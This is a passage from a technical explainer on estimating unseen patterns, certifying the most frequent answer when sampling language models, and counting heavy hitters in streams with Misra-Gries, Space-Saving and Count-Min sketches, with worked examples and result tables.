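A large missing mass therefore doesn't mean that a common pattern is missing. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), 21 unseen meanings with a share of 1% each make up a missing mass of 21%, but 2,100 unseen meanings with a share of 0.01% each would add up to the same total. Colombi and colleagues make this point about missing mass in general and bound the largest unseen share instead. In cancer data, they found new mutations at an almost constant rate as they added tumours, but their bounds imply that each unseen mutation occurs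 in fewer than 5% of tumours for the four cancers they show. For breast cancer, the bound is close to 1%.

A small missing mass is more informative, because no unseen pattern can have a larger share than all the unseen patterns together. If the missing mass is below 1%, the analyst hasn't missed any heavy hitters at φ = 1%. But proving that the missing mass is this small takes many samples. The 95% guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* allows an error of 16 percentage points at n = 1,000, although the typical error in the running example is only about two. Even if no pattern had appeared exactly once, this guarantee would need about 257,000 samples to put the missing mass below 1%, while the union bound needs only 761 to rule out a missed heavy hitter.

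Missing mass is more useful when any new pattern, however rare, would matter. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses it to bound the probability that a coding agent's next session fails in a way that testers haven't seen. A thousand unseen kinds of failure, each with a probability of 0.01%, would together affect up to 10% of sessions, but a search for heavy hitters would find none of them.

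The estimate uses f₁, the number of patterns that appear only once, so it depends heavily on the matching rule. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) warns that if paraphrases stay separate, f₁ rises and the missing mass looks too large. A rule that merges unrelated outputs lowers f₁ and can make a sample look more complete than it is.

The estimate also gives little information about how many patterns remain. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* describes a way to estimate the total number of meanings by dividing the number seen by 1 − f₁/n. The formula is undefined if every sample has a different meaning, because the divisor is then zero. In the running example, 1,000 samples contain about 568 different patterns, and the formula gives roughly 1,200 when the true number is 5,003. It underestimates because 1 − f₁/n estimates the total probability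 of the patterns seen, and a few common patterns can make up much of the probability while most patterns remain unseen.

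## When can sampling stop because the most frequent answer is known?

Sampling can stop once the leading answer is so far ahead that no rival, seen or unseen, could plausibly be as common. The test for this lead must also account for being repeated as samples come in. If the samples are independent, a dozen can be enough when a model nearly always gives the same answer, but it can take tens of thousands when two answers are nearly tied.

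Researchers developed most early-stopping rules to reduce the computation needed for majority voting. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a program asks a model the same question several times and submits the most frequent answer, even if its share is below half. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. An answer picked at random from five was right 76% of the time, and the most frequent of the five was right 85% of the time. Five samples are more than an easy question needs and may be too few for a hard one, so it makes sense to decide when to stop based on the answers so far.

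### Why repeated checks mislead

Suppose a model gives each of two answers with 50% probability. An analyst who applies an ordinary two-tailed test at the 5% level once, after drawing 1,000 samples, will wrongly declare a leader about 5% of the time. If the analyst tests after every 100 samples and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false leader rises to about 19%. Testing after every ten samples raises it to about 37%. With no limit on the number of samples, the analyst is certain to find a "significant" leader eventually.

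If two answers are equally likely, waiting for a larger lead only delays the mistake of naming one as the most frequent. The lead moves up or down by one with each sample, and it eventually reaches any size. One answer gets ahead by ten after 100 samples on average. Statisticians call using the results so far to decide when to stop "optional stopping". It invalidates a test designed for a fixed sample size, but other tests allow for it.

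*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that stay valid whenever and for whatever reason an analyst stops sampling. An anytime-valid test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true hypothesis, however long sampling continues.

### Building a test from bets

One way to build such a test is to bet against the hypothesis that answer r is no more common than a rival answer a. The analyst starts with a score of 1 and bets a fraction λ of the current score on r before each sample. Seeing r multiplies the score by 1 + λ, seeing a multiplies it by 1 − λ, and any other answer leaves it unchanged.

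If r and a both have a share of p, the expected multiplier is

p(1 + λ) + p(1 − λ) + (1 − 2p) = 1.

If r is rarer than a, the expected multiplier is below 1, so the score isn't expected to grow when the hypothesis is true.

Ville's inequality turns this into a test. If a score starts at 1, never becomes negative and its expected value never grows, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, a gambler who starts with 1, can't go into debt and stops on reaching 20 will get there at most 5% of the time. If it happened more often, the gambler would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible when the bets have no expected gain. The analyst can therefore check the score after every sample and reject the hypothesis as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis.

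After any number of samples, the score is (1 + λ) to the power of r's count, times (1 − λ) to the power of a's count. In the running example, 100 samples contain 30 of A, 8 of B and 2 of C on average. With λ = 0.5, those counts give a score of about 750 for A against B, far above 20. The score for B against C is 6.4, so the analyst has to keep sampling.

The score can also rise and then fall. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) shows that reporting the highest score so far exaggerates the evidence only to a limited degree, and that 1 divided by that score can serve as a p-value. A score that peaked at 25 gives a p-value of 0.04 even if it later drops to 3.

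The score's growth depends on the size of the bet, λ. If r leads a by 55 to 45, a score with λ = 0.5 has fallen almost to zero, while one with λ = 0.1 has grown to 1.65. Since the best λ depends on the unknown shares, an analyst can run several scores with different values of λ and average them. The average also starts at 1 and can't be expected to grow, so the guarantee still holds.

### Comparing the leader with each rival

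Most questions have more than two possible answers. *Sequential Mode Estimation with Oracle Queries* (Shah, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) studies rules that decide when to stop and name the most frequent answer, with a chosen probability of being right. In one version, each query reveals the answer in one sample. In the other, each query reveals only whether two samples match, as when an analyst must run an entailment classifier for each comparison.

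*PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (2021) compares two ways to extend a two-answer test to many answers. One-versus-rest computes an interval for each answer's share and stops when the interval for the leader, the most frequent answer so far, lies above all the others. One-versus-one compares the leader directly with each rival, ignoring samples that gave neither answer. For many common types of interval, one-versus-one is guaranteed to stop no later than one-versus-rest.

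The paper also proves that its one-versus-one rule is close to the best possible when the permitted chance of error, δ, is very small. If the two most common answers have shares p₁ and p₂, the expected number of samples is then roughly

ln(1/δ) / [p₁ ln(2p₁/(p₁ + p₂)) + p₂ ln(2p₂/(p₁ + p₂))].

At δ = 5%, the formula gives about 44 samples when A's share is 30% and B's is 8%, but about 35,000 if B's share is 29%. It is only a rough guide at a δ this large, but it shows that when two shares are close, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of samples needed.

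### Certifying the mode

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, brought anytime-valid tests to majority voting with their Martingale Majority Certificate. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. According to the paper's project page, the certificate tracks the leading answer's margin as answers arrive. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) explains that it uses betting scores and Ville's inequality to control the chance of a false certificate, however long sampling lasts.

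The certificate works poorly when many rare answers add up to a large share. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) point out in *CITE* that it tests a stronger condition than being the mode. Roughly, the leading answer has to be more common than the tail of rare answers combined, as well as more common than each rival. Pattern A, at 30%, is nearly four times as common as B but only half as common as the tail, at 60%, so the certificate would probably not confirm it as the mode. In a simulation meant to resemble model outputs, the certificate succeeded in at most 0.2% of runs with up to 2,048 samples.

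CITE, the method that Ota and colleagues propose, tests whether one answer, named in advance, is more common than every other. It doesn't need a list of possible answers, and the number of possible answers can be infinite. With a permitted error of ε, it stops when two conditions hold:

- The betting score for the named answer against the current runner-up is at least 3/ε.
- A lower limit on the named answer's share is above an upper limit on the share of any answer that hasn't appeared.

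Both limits remain valid whenever sampling stops. The method allots ε/3 to the betting score and ε/3 to each limit, so at ε = 5% the score must reach 60. After 100 samples, the second limit implies that no unseen answer has a share above about 6.6%. If A has by then appeared 30 times and B 8 times, both conditions hold comfortably.

The score needs no correction for the number of rivals. If the named answer isn't the unique mode, some rival is at least as common. Once that rival has appeared, the current runner-up has appeared at least as often, so the score against the runner-up can't exceed the score against that rival. A false certificate therefore requires the score against one fixed rival to reach 60, which Ville's inequality makes unlikely. The second condition covers the case where that rival hasn't appeared yet.

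In the simulation where the Martingale Majority Certificate almost never succeeded, CITE certified the mode in 93% of runs with at most 512 samples. Ota and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, science and emergency-room questions. On the emergency-room questions, CITE certified at least 98% of Qwen3-30B's modes after about 12 samples on average, while a fixed-size test with a Bonferroni correction certified 11% of them with 256 or more samples. On science olympiad problems, where GPT-OSS-20B gave about 250 different answers per problem, CITE certified about twice as many modes as the Martingale Majority Certificate with up to 1,024 samples.

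The researchers measured false certificates by naming the runner-up instead of the mode. The highest false-certificate rate for any method was 5.2%, and chance could explain the excess over the permitted 5%. Being able to stop at any time modestly reduced the share of modes CITE certified, which was up to 8.7 percentage points lower than the share certified by one fixed-size test.

CITE's main restriction is that the analyst must name the answer before seeing the samples used in the test. A simple workaround is to draw a small pilot sample, name its most frequent answer, and run CITE on fresh samples. If that answer is wrong, the test will probably never stop, and it has at most an ε chance of certifying the answer. Ota and colleagues leave open whether a version that tracks the current most frequent answer could remain as efficient when there are very many possible answers.

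### Using a prior to stop sooner

Bayesian rules start with a prior, an assumption about which answer distributions are likely, and update it as samples arrive. The rule in *Best-of-∞* reserves some probability for answers that haven't appeared. After each sample, it generates 1,000 random distributions that fit the counts so far and checks how often the current leader comes first. It then calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the samples favour the hypothesis that the leader is the model's most frequent answer over the hypothesis that it isn't. Sampling stops when the Bayes factor passes a threshold.

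Komiyama and colleagues tested 11 open models on four sets of mathematics and science problems, drawing from at least 80 stored answers for each model and problem. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, their stopping rule needed an average of three samples to match the accuracy of always drawing ten, and about ten to match the accuracy of always drawing 100. The rule saved a smaller share of tokens than of samples, because it stops earliest on easy problems, where answers tend to be short.

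This rule is guaranteed to find the mode only in the limit, as both the threshold and the maximum number of samples grow without bound. There is no proof that a particular threshold, such as 10 or 100, keeps the error below a particular level.

Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, use a more informative prior, which specifies the shares of the answers but not which answer has which share. In the running example, it would specify that one pattern has 30%, another 8% and so on, but not that A is the one with 30%. An exact calculation has to consider every way of assigning answers to shares, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of answers grows.

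Their shortcut counts the two most frequent answers separately and pools the rest. They prove that for very small δ, to a first approximation, this needs no more samples than the exact calculation. Their formula gives about 10 samples for A and B at δ = 5%, compared with the 44 needed without a prior. Counting only the most frequent answer separately would take about 15.

In a simulation with eight answers, of which the top two had shares of 50% and 20%, the shortcut took 12.4 samples on average at a 95% target and the exact rule took 12.1. Adaptive self-consistency, an earlier rule without this information, took 24.6 and found the mode 99.5% of the time, so it used more samples than the target required. At a 70% target, it stopped too early, after one sample, and found the mode only half the time.

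In practice, users rarely know the exact share of each answer for a new question, so Huang and colleagues also tested a prior learned from other questions. They redrew answers from 40 stored responses per question on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table shows the results at a 99% target.

| Model | Samples with the learned prior | Samples with adaptive self-consistency | Mode found with the learned prior |
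|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.2 | 8.0 | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.1 | 7.6 | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.1 | 12.0 | 98.6% |

The rule reduced the number of samples by roughly a quarter to a third, though it fell slightly short of the target for Llama. At a 95% target, it stopped after a single sample for Qwen and GPT-4o mini, and that sample was the most frequent answer 95.3% and 96.9% of the time, respectively. One sample was enough because these models usually gave the same answer almost every time.

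The Bayesian target is an average over questions like those used to build the prior, and one sample cannot show whether the current question is atypical of them. CITE's guarantee, by contrast, holds for each question separately. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a biased prior is an open question. Their rule is therefore better suited to large numbers of routine questions than to an audit of one important prompt.

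Counting the second answer also helps distinguish between possible priors. Suppose the top two shares might be 51% and 10%, or 49% and 48%. A leader with about 50% of the samples fits both cases, and in the second case it could easily be the answer whose true share is 48%. If the true shares are 51% and 10%, a rule that counts only the leader needs over 80 times as many samples as a rule with no prior when δ is very small.

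### Declining to answer

A program with a limited budget may run out of samples before the most frequent answer is clear. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that can return no answer in such cases. The rule estimates the gap in frequency between the top two answers and subtracts a margin of error. If the remaining gap is large enough, sampling continues until one answer appears several times in a row, and the rule then returns the most frequent answer overall. If the gap stays too small, the rule calculates whether the rest of the budget could settle which answer is most frequent, and returns no answer if it couldn't.

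BARS has two modes. The certified mode limits the chance of a wrong answer, but it needs an upper limit on the number of possible answers and a very large number of samples. In simulations with ten possible answers and a maximum of 1,000 samples, it used 997 samples on average when the most frequent answer led by about 80 percentage points. When the lead was 40 points, it returned no answer 97% of the time. The practical mode needed about 14 samples at the 80-point lead and 40 at the 40-point lead, and made no errors in either case, but no theorem limits its chance of error.

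Liu and colleagues used the practical mode in their tests with a real model, Qwen2.5-7B. They took 80 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 80 from the harder MATH, with 16 stored answers for each question.

| Rule | GSM8K: answered | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: samples | MATH: answered | MATH: accuracy | MATH: samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8 | 100% | 88.8% | 8.0 | 100% | 70.0% | 8.0 |
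| Fixed at 16 | 100% | 88.8% | 16.0 | 100% | 73.8% | 16.0 |
| Stop when a window of 3 answers agrees | 100% | 88.8% | 4.3 | 100% | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| Martingale Majority Certificate | 100% | 88.8% | 15.8 | 100% | 73.8% | 15.8 |
| BARS, practical mode | 81.2% | 93.8% | 6.2 | 50.0% | 82.5% | 7.8 |

*Accuracy covers answered questions only. The number of samples is an average over all questions.*

BARS is more accurate only because it leaves some questions unanswered. The 16-sample vote was right on 71 of the 80 GSM8K questions, including 10 of the 15 that BARS left unanswered. The vote was therefore right on 61 of the 65 that BARS answered, or 93.8%, the same accuracy as BARS. On MATH, the vote was right on 33 of the 40 questions that BARS answered, or 82.5%, which again matches BARS. The unanswered questions were harder, but the vote was still right on about two-thirds of them, so most of the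 withheld answers would have been correct.

For someone who has to answer every question, the simple window rule was just as accurate as drawing 16 samples and used fewer, though it comes with no guarantee. With only 80 questions per set, the small differences between rules in the table could easily be due to chance. The Martingale Majority Certificate saved almost no samples here because 16 samples rarely provide the evidence it requires.

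### Choosing a stopping rule

These rules all assume independent samples from one fixed distribution. They differ in what else they need and in what they promise.

| Rule | What else it needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Martingale Majority Certificate | A leader that outweighs the combined tail | At most an ε chance of ever certifying falsely |
| CITE | An answer named in advance | At most an ε chance of ever certifying falsely |
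| *Best-of-∞* | A setting for how likely new answers are | Finds the mode in the limit of unlimited sampling |
| Bayesian stopping with the top two answers | Answer shares from similar questions | Reaches the target on average if the prior is right |
| BARS, certified mode | An upper limit on the number of answers | Limits the chance of answering wrongly |
| BARS, practical mode | Settings tuned by experiment | None |

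The reported savings aren't directly comparable because the models, questions and baselines differ. CITE fits best when an analyst studying a model's outputs must state an error rate and the outputs have a long tail. The Bayesian rules make more sense for a service that answers thousands of similar questions and can tolerate an occasional wrong mode.

### What a known mode leaves open

A certified mode can still be a wrong answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that if there are at most m possible answers and the correct one's share exceeds every other's by at least Δ, a vote over b samples is wrong with probability at most (m − 1)e^(−bΔ²/2). More samples therefore quickly reduce errors when the correct answer is the mode, but they increase errors when it isn't. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same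 wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote over 101 samples is right only about 2% of the time.

A real model's most frequent answer can be wrong when its second most frequent answer is correct. In the CommonsenseQA data that Huang and colleagues used, the most frequent answer was correct for 87.6% of questions, and the correct answer was among the two most frequent for 93.3%.

Near-ties take many samples to resolve under any stopping rule. Liu and colleagues prove that, for two answers separated by a gap Δ, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to 1/Δ². In their simulations, a vote over 200 samples picked the wrong answer 21% to 33% of the time when the gap was five percentage points or less. Even the practical mode of BARS, which gave no answer to most questions at a five-point gap, was wrong on 19% to 37% of those it answered. When two answers are this close, an analyst can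 often report both as common without establishing which is more frequent.

A sample large enough to identify the mode may be too small to reveal other heavy hitters. After 44 samples, there is a 41% chance that pattern C hasn't appeared. Ota and colleagues extend CITE to certify a set of top answers, but the set has a fixed size, so it may not contain exactly the answers above a threshold φ.

For a complete list at φ = 1%, the analyst still needs about 760 samples. CITE's limit on unseen answers shows that the analyst can check the results repeatedly without requiring more samples. A pattern that is still missing after 1,000 samples was also missing after 760, so later checks do not add to the chance of missing it.

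## How can frequent patterns be counted with a fixed number of counters?

A program with k − 1 counters can read a stream of any length once and be certain to keep every item that makes up more than 1/k of it. The counts are approximate, but the analyst knows the largest possible error in advance. *Cuckoo Heavy Keeper and the balancing act of maintaining heavy hitters* (Ngo and Papatriantafilou, 2024) reports that companies such as AT&T, Google and Cloudflare use methods for finding frequent items, or "heavy hitters", to analyse network traffic. For model outputs, these methods are most useful when the items are phrases, because a table of every phrase may not fit in memory.

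Cormode's *Misra-Gries Summaries* explains why an exact list needs so much more memory. Suppose a stream contains N different items, once each, followed by N copies of one item. That item makes up more than half of the stream only if it was also among the first N. To answer correctly whichever item is repeated, the program must record all of the first N items.

### Finding a majority with one counter

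The simplest case is k = 2, which needs one counter. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore invented the method in 1980, as Moore recalls on his web page *A Linear Time Majority Vote Algorithm*. The program stores one candidate and a count, which starts at 0. It then does one of three things with each item:

- If the count is 0, the item becomes the candidate and the count becomes 1.
- If the item matches the candidate, the count goes up by 1.
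- If it doesn't match, the count goes down by 1.

*A Fast Majority Vote Algorithm* compares this to a fight at a political convention, where delegates for different candidates knock each other down in pairs. If one candidate has more than half of the delegates, the other delegates run out first, leaving only that candidate's supporters standing.

In Moore's example, A A A C C B B C C C B C C, the candidate changes from A to B to C, and the count ends at 3 because the other ten items cancel in five pairs. C has a majority, with 7 of the 13 items.

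If no item has a majority, the final candidate can be almost any item. The stream a a b b c ends with c, the rarest item, as the candidate. The program therefore has to read the stream again and count how often the candidate occurs. One counter doesn't help in the running example, because even pattern A has a share of only 30%.

### Misra–Gries

Misra and Gries (1982), in *Finding Repeated Elements*, extended the method from pairs to groups of k different items. The program stores up to k − 1 items, each with a count, and follows these rules:

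1. If the new item is already stored, add 1 to its count.
2. If it isn't stored and a counter is free, store it with a count of 1.
3. If it isn't stored and no counter is free, subtract 1 from every count and drop any item whose count reaches 0. The new item is not stored.

The table shows what happens to the stream a b a c a b d a with two counters, so k = 3.

| Item read | Stored counts afterwards |
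|---|---|
| a | a 1 |
| b | a 1, b 1 |
| a | a 2, b 1 |
| c | a 1 |
| a | a 2 |
| b | a 2, b 1 |
| d | a 1 |
| a | a 2 |

The program ends with a count of 2 for `a`, although `a` occurred 4 times. The count is 2 too low because the program subtracted 1 from the counters for both `a` and `b` when `c` arrived, and again when `d` arrived.

Every subtraction cancels k occurrences, one of each of the k − 1 stored items and one of the new item. A stream of n items allows at most n/k subtractions, and each cancels at most one occurrence of a given item. A count can therefore be at most n/k too low, and it can never be too high. Here n/k is 8/3, so no count can be more than 2 too low. An item that occurs more than n/k times can't lose all its occurrences, so it is still stored at the end.

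Since k determines the error, it makes sense to base k on the error the analyst can accept rather than on the threshold φ. If k is only 1/φ, an item just above the threshold could end with a count of 1, the same as an item that occurred once. Ngo and Papatriantafilou warn that counter-based methods can estimate frequencies badly, but the versions they describe have only about 1/φ counters.

In the lecture notes *Heavy Hitters*, Phillips instead sets k to 1/ε, where ε is the largest acceptable error as a fraction of the stream. With k = 1,000, counts are too low by at most 0.1% of the stream. To find every item that makes up more than 1% of the stream, the analyst lists the items whose stored counts are above 0.9% of it.

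### Space-Saving

Space-Saving replaces items instead of subtracting from every count. Metwally, Agrawal and El Abbadi designed it to let an online advertising broker with about 120 million monthly visitors check which visitors clicked often, with a new record arriving every 50 microseconds (*Efficient Computation of Frequent and Top-k Elements in Data Streams*).

The first two rules are the same as in Misra–Gries. When an unstored item arrives and no counter is free, it replaces the item with the smallest count. The new item's count starts at the old count plus 1, and the program stores the old count as the new item's error bound. The table shows the same stream with two counters. Error bounds above 0 are in brackets.

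| Item read | Stored counts afterwards |
|---|---|
| a | a 1 |
| b | a 1, b 1 |
| a | a 2, b 1 |
| c | a 2, c 2 (1) |
| a | a 3, c 2 (1) |
| b | a 3, b 3 (2) |
| d | a 3, d 4 (3) |
| a | a 4, d 4 (3) |

When d arrives, a and b are tied at 3, and the program in this example replaces b. It ends with a and d both at 4, although d occurred only once. The error bound for a is 0, so its count is exact. The error bound for d is 3, which means d occurred between 1 and 4 times.

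Breaking the tie the other way would have lost this information. If d had replaced a, the last item would have brought a back with a count of 4 and an error bound of 3, the same values as d.

Each item read adds 1 to the total of the counts, so after n items the counts add up to n. With m counters, the smallest count is therefore at most n/m. A new item takes over the smallest count at the time, and the smallest count never falls, so no stored count is too high by more than the current smallest count. For the same reason, an item that isn't stored can't have occurred more often than the smallest count. Space-Saving therefore never misses an item that occurs more than n/m times, but it can list false candidates such as d.

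The analyst subtracts each candidate's error bound from its count to find which candidates are certain to be heavy hitters. At φ = 40%, or 3.2 occurrences, a is certain because 4 − 0 = 4 is above the threshold. The result for d is 1, so d remains a possible heavy hitter until someone counts its occurrences exactly.

Cormode explains that Misra–Gries with k − 1 counters and Space-Saving with k counters are two forms of the same method. On the example stream, Space-Saving with three counters ends with a at 4, b at 2 and d at 2. Subtracting the smallest count from all three leaves only a at 2, which is the Misra–Gries result with two counters. Cormode reports that Space-Saving's overestimates tend to be closer to the true counts in experiments, but analysts can easily convert between the two.

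### Lossy Counting

Lossy Counting, which Manku and Motwani published in 2002, limits the error to a chosen level and lets the number of counters vary. The program divides the stream into rounds of 1/ε items and counts the items in each round. At the end of the round, it subtracts 1 from each count and drops the zeros, so after n items no count is more than εn too low. With rounds of three items, the example stream ends with a count of 2 for a and 1 for d. Berinde, Cormode and colleagues note in *Space-optimal Heavy Hitters with Strong Error Bounds* that a number of counters proportional to 1/ε is enough for randomly ordered streams, but that some orders need more, and the number then grows with the logarithm of εn. For ten billion items and ε = 1%, Metwally and colleagues put the worst case at 1,843 counters, compared with 100 for Space-Saving.

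### Checking the candidates

If the outputs are still available, the program can read them a second time and count only the candidates. This gives each candidate's exact share of the sample, so the program can remove every false candidate. The first pass can't miss an item that occurs more than n/k times, so the two passes produce an exact list of such items. Cormode's memory argument doesn't rule this out because it applies to a single pass.

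Moore pointed out that his method suited votes stored on magnetic tape, which might need rewinding once. Saved model outputs can also be reread from storage. Ten million outputs of 4 kilobytes each take up 40 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk even if a table of all their phrases doesn't fit in memory.

The second pass has to use the same labels as the first. If a language model labels the outputs and gives some of them different labels the second time, the program counts a different stream and the guarantee no longer applies. Saving the labels during the first pass prevents this. If neither the outputs nor the labels can be saved, Space-Saving's error bounds are the best available check.

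### Why a few common items reduce the error

The n/k limit is often too pessimistic. Berinde and colleagues prove that the error depends only on the part of the stream outside the most common items. For Misra–Gries, the proof takes a few lines. Let d be the number of subtractions. Each one cancels k occurrences, so the final counts add up to n − dk. The j most frequent items each lose at most d occurrences. If R is the number of occurrences of all other items, the final counts of those j items add up to at least n − R − jd. It follows that

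n − dk ≥ n − R − jd, and therefore d ≤ R/(k − j).

This holds for any j below k, so the analyst can use whichever j gives the lowest limit. In the example stream, a has 4 of the 8 occurrences. With j = 1 the limit is 4/(3 − 1) = 2, and the count for a was too low by exactly 2.

The two limits can differ greatly when one answer dominates a model's output. In Parikh's census, 95% of the answers for trees were "oak". With k = 11, the simple limit on the error is about 9% of the stream, but the tail-based limit is 5%/10, or 0.5%.

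### Choosing k for the running example

Suppose the 10,000 samples contain A 3,000 times, B 800 times and C 200 times, with the other 6,000 outputs in the tail. Misra–Gries is guaranteed to keep C if 200 is more than 10,000/k, so k must be at least 51, which means 50 counters. The same counters also keep A and B, which are more common. Each count can be up to 196 too low, which lowers an output's estimated share of the samples by up to 1.96 percentage points.

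| k | Counters | Largest undercount, n/k | Largest undercount given the tail | Possible stored count for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 196 (1.96 points) | 125 (1.25 points) | 75 to 200 |
| 101 | 100 | 99 (0.99 points) | 61 (0.61 points) | 139 to 200 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 (0.10 points) | 6 (0.06 points) | 194 to 200 |

*The last two columns use the limit R/(k − j) with R = 6,000 and j = 3.*

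Before sampling, an analyst doesn't know the size of the tail, so choosing k with the simple limit is safer. A larger k also allows for chance variation in the counts. If C happened to appear only 180 times, the simple limit would no longer guarantee that 50 counters keep it, but 100 counters would still be enough.

Space-Saving with 50 counters would also keep A, B and C, but its list would be misleading. The counts must add up to 10,000, so the 47 counters holding tail patterns would average about 128 each, or 1.3% of the samples. At φ = 1%, the list would probably contain 50 patterns, only three of them real heavy hitters. Subtracting the error bounds would show that the other 47 are false positives. With 100 counters, the tail patterns would average about 62, well below the threshold of 100.

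Counting phrases takes many more counters than counting labels. Each 500-word story contains 496 five-word runs, so a run that appears once in 1% of the stories makes up only one in 49,600 items in the stream. Keeping every run more common than this takes about 49,600 counters, regardless of the number of stories. To count stories rather than total occurrences, the program should add each run only once per story, which it can do by holding one story in memory at a time.

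### Combining summaries from several machines

Large sampling jobs often run on several machines, each with its own summary. According to Cormode, Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2012 that these summaries can be merged without making the guarantee worse. To merge Misra–Gries summaries, the program adds the counts for each item. If more than k − 1 items remain, it subtracts the kth largest count from every count and drops any item whose count is then 0 or below.

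Suppose k = 3, and one machine has counts of 5 for a and 3 for b, while another has 4 for a and 2 for c. Adding them gives 9 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c, which is one item too many. Subtracting 2 from each count removes c and leaves 7 for a and 1 for b. Each unit subtracted cancels three different items, just as it would in a single stream, so the final counts are at most n/k too low, where n is now the combined length. The program can repeat this for any number of machines, in any order. An earlier method by Berinde and colleagues needed up to three times as many counters to give a merged summary the same guarantee as a single one.

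Merging works only if every machine uses the same labels. If two machines label the same pattern differently, it becomes two items in the merged summary. Cluster numbers are even worse, because cluster 7 on one machine may be unrelated to cluster 7 on another.

Removing outputs from a summary is harder, but an analyst might need to do it after discovering, for example, that one batch came from the wrong model. The easiest solution is to keep a summary for each batch and merge only the good ones. *The SpaceSaving± Family of Algorithms for Data Streams with Bounded Deletions* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes another method, which keeps one Space-Saving summary for added items and a second for removed items, then subtracts the second estimate from the first. If half of the items are eventually removed, the paper's proof uses 6/ε counters to keep the error within a fraction ε of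 the number of items that remain, compared with 1/ε when nothing is removed.

### Could another method use less memory?

No deterministic method based on counters can do much better than Space-Saving. Metwally and colleagues prove this with two streams that differ only in their last item. Both start with m + 1 distinct items that each occur L times, so a program with m counters has no record of at least one of them. One stream then ends with an unrecorded item and the other with a new one. The program can't distinguish these two items, so it gives them the same estimate. Their true counts are L + 1 and 1, so the estimate must be wrong by at least L/2 in one of the streams. Space-Saving therefore uses at most about twice as many counters as necessary.

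This argument doesn't cover methods that store something other than counters. Wang (2024), in *Tight Streaming Lower Bounds for Deterministic Approximate Counting*, covers them by measuring memory in bits. If there are U possible items, Misra–Gries needs a number of bits proportional to

k(log(n/k) + log(U/k)).

Roughly, the log(U/k) term is the memory needed to record which items are stored, and the log(n/k) term is the memory needed for their counts. Wang proves that every deterministic one-pass method that returns both the list and the estimated counts needs at least this much memory, up to a constant factor. Misra–Gries is therefore space-optimal among these methods.

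Researchers already knew that the memory for recording the items was unavoidable, but not whether the memory for the counts was. Even for a single yes-or-no label with an allowed error of a third of the stream, nobody had ruled out a program with only ten memory states. Wang showed that approximate counting, like exact counting, needs a number of states that grows in proportion to the length of the stream.

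It is still an open question whether a method that returns only the list could use less memory. The result also doesn't apply to randomised methods, such as sketches based on hash functions. For a yes-or-no label, randomness makes the problem easy because a program can get a good estimate by counting a small random subset of the stream.

### What the error bounds cover

The error limits for all three methods hold for any order of the stream, so an analyst can process all the outputs from one prompt before starting on the next. The order can still change the actual error. In an example from Metwally and colleagues, Space-Saving with two counters ends with a smallest count of 1 on the stream X Z Y Y and 2 on X Y Y Z. Both are within the limit of n/m = 2. Zhao and colleagues note that deterministic methods are inherently robust to an adversary, which matters when later samples depend on earlier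 results.

These limits apply only to the stream the program read. With k = 1,000, the stored share of A is within 0.1 percentage points of its share in the 10,000 samples. Estimating how often the model produces A adds a sampling error of about 0.9 points either way at 95% confidence, assuming the samples are independent. For C, the sampling error is about 0.3 points. Using more than 999 counters would therefore barely improve either estimate, but drawing four times as many samples would halve the sampling error.

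## What do hash-based sketches add, and when are they worth using?

Hash-based sketches support subtraction, so an analyst can remove a faulty batch, drop last month's data, or subtract one model's counts from another's. These operations are difficult with Misra–Gries or Space-Saving. For finding common items alone, a sketch usually needs more memory than those methods, and most collections of model outputs are small enough to count exactly.

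A sketch is a table of counters that many items share. A hash function assigns each item to a counter by turning the item into a number that looks random but is always the same for that item, so the program doesn't have to store the items themselves.

### Count-Min

The simplest widely used sketch is Count-Min, which Cormode and Muthukrishnan (2003) introduced in *An Improved Data Stream Summary*. It uses a table of counters with several rows, each with its own hash function. When an item arrives, the program hashes it to one counter in each row and adds 1 to each of those counters. To estimate the item's count, it looks up the same counters and takes the smallest value.

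The table below shows the stream a b a c a b d a in a sketch with two rows of three counters. Items b and c share a counter in the first row, and a and c share one in the second.

| Item | True count | Counter in row 1 | Counter in row 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An estimate can't be too low, because each of an item's counters includes every occurrence of that item. It is too high only if the item collides with some other item in every row, as c does here.

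The error bound follows from the expected number of collisions. In a row with w counters, any other item has a 1/w chance of sharing a given item's counter, so in a stream of n items the others add at most n/w to that counter on average. This excess is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds en/w (where e is about 2.718) with probability at most 1/e, or 37%. The estimate is off by more than en/w only if this happens in all d rows, which has probability at most e^(−d).

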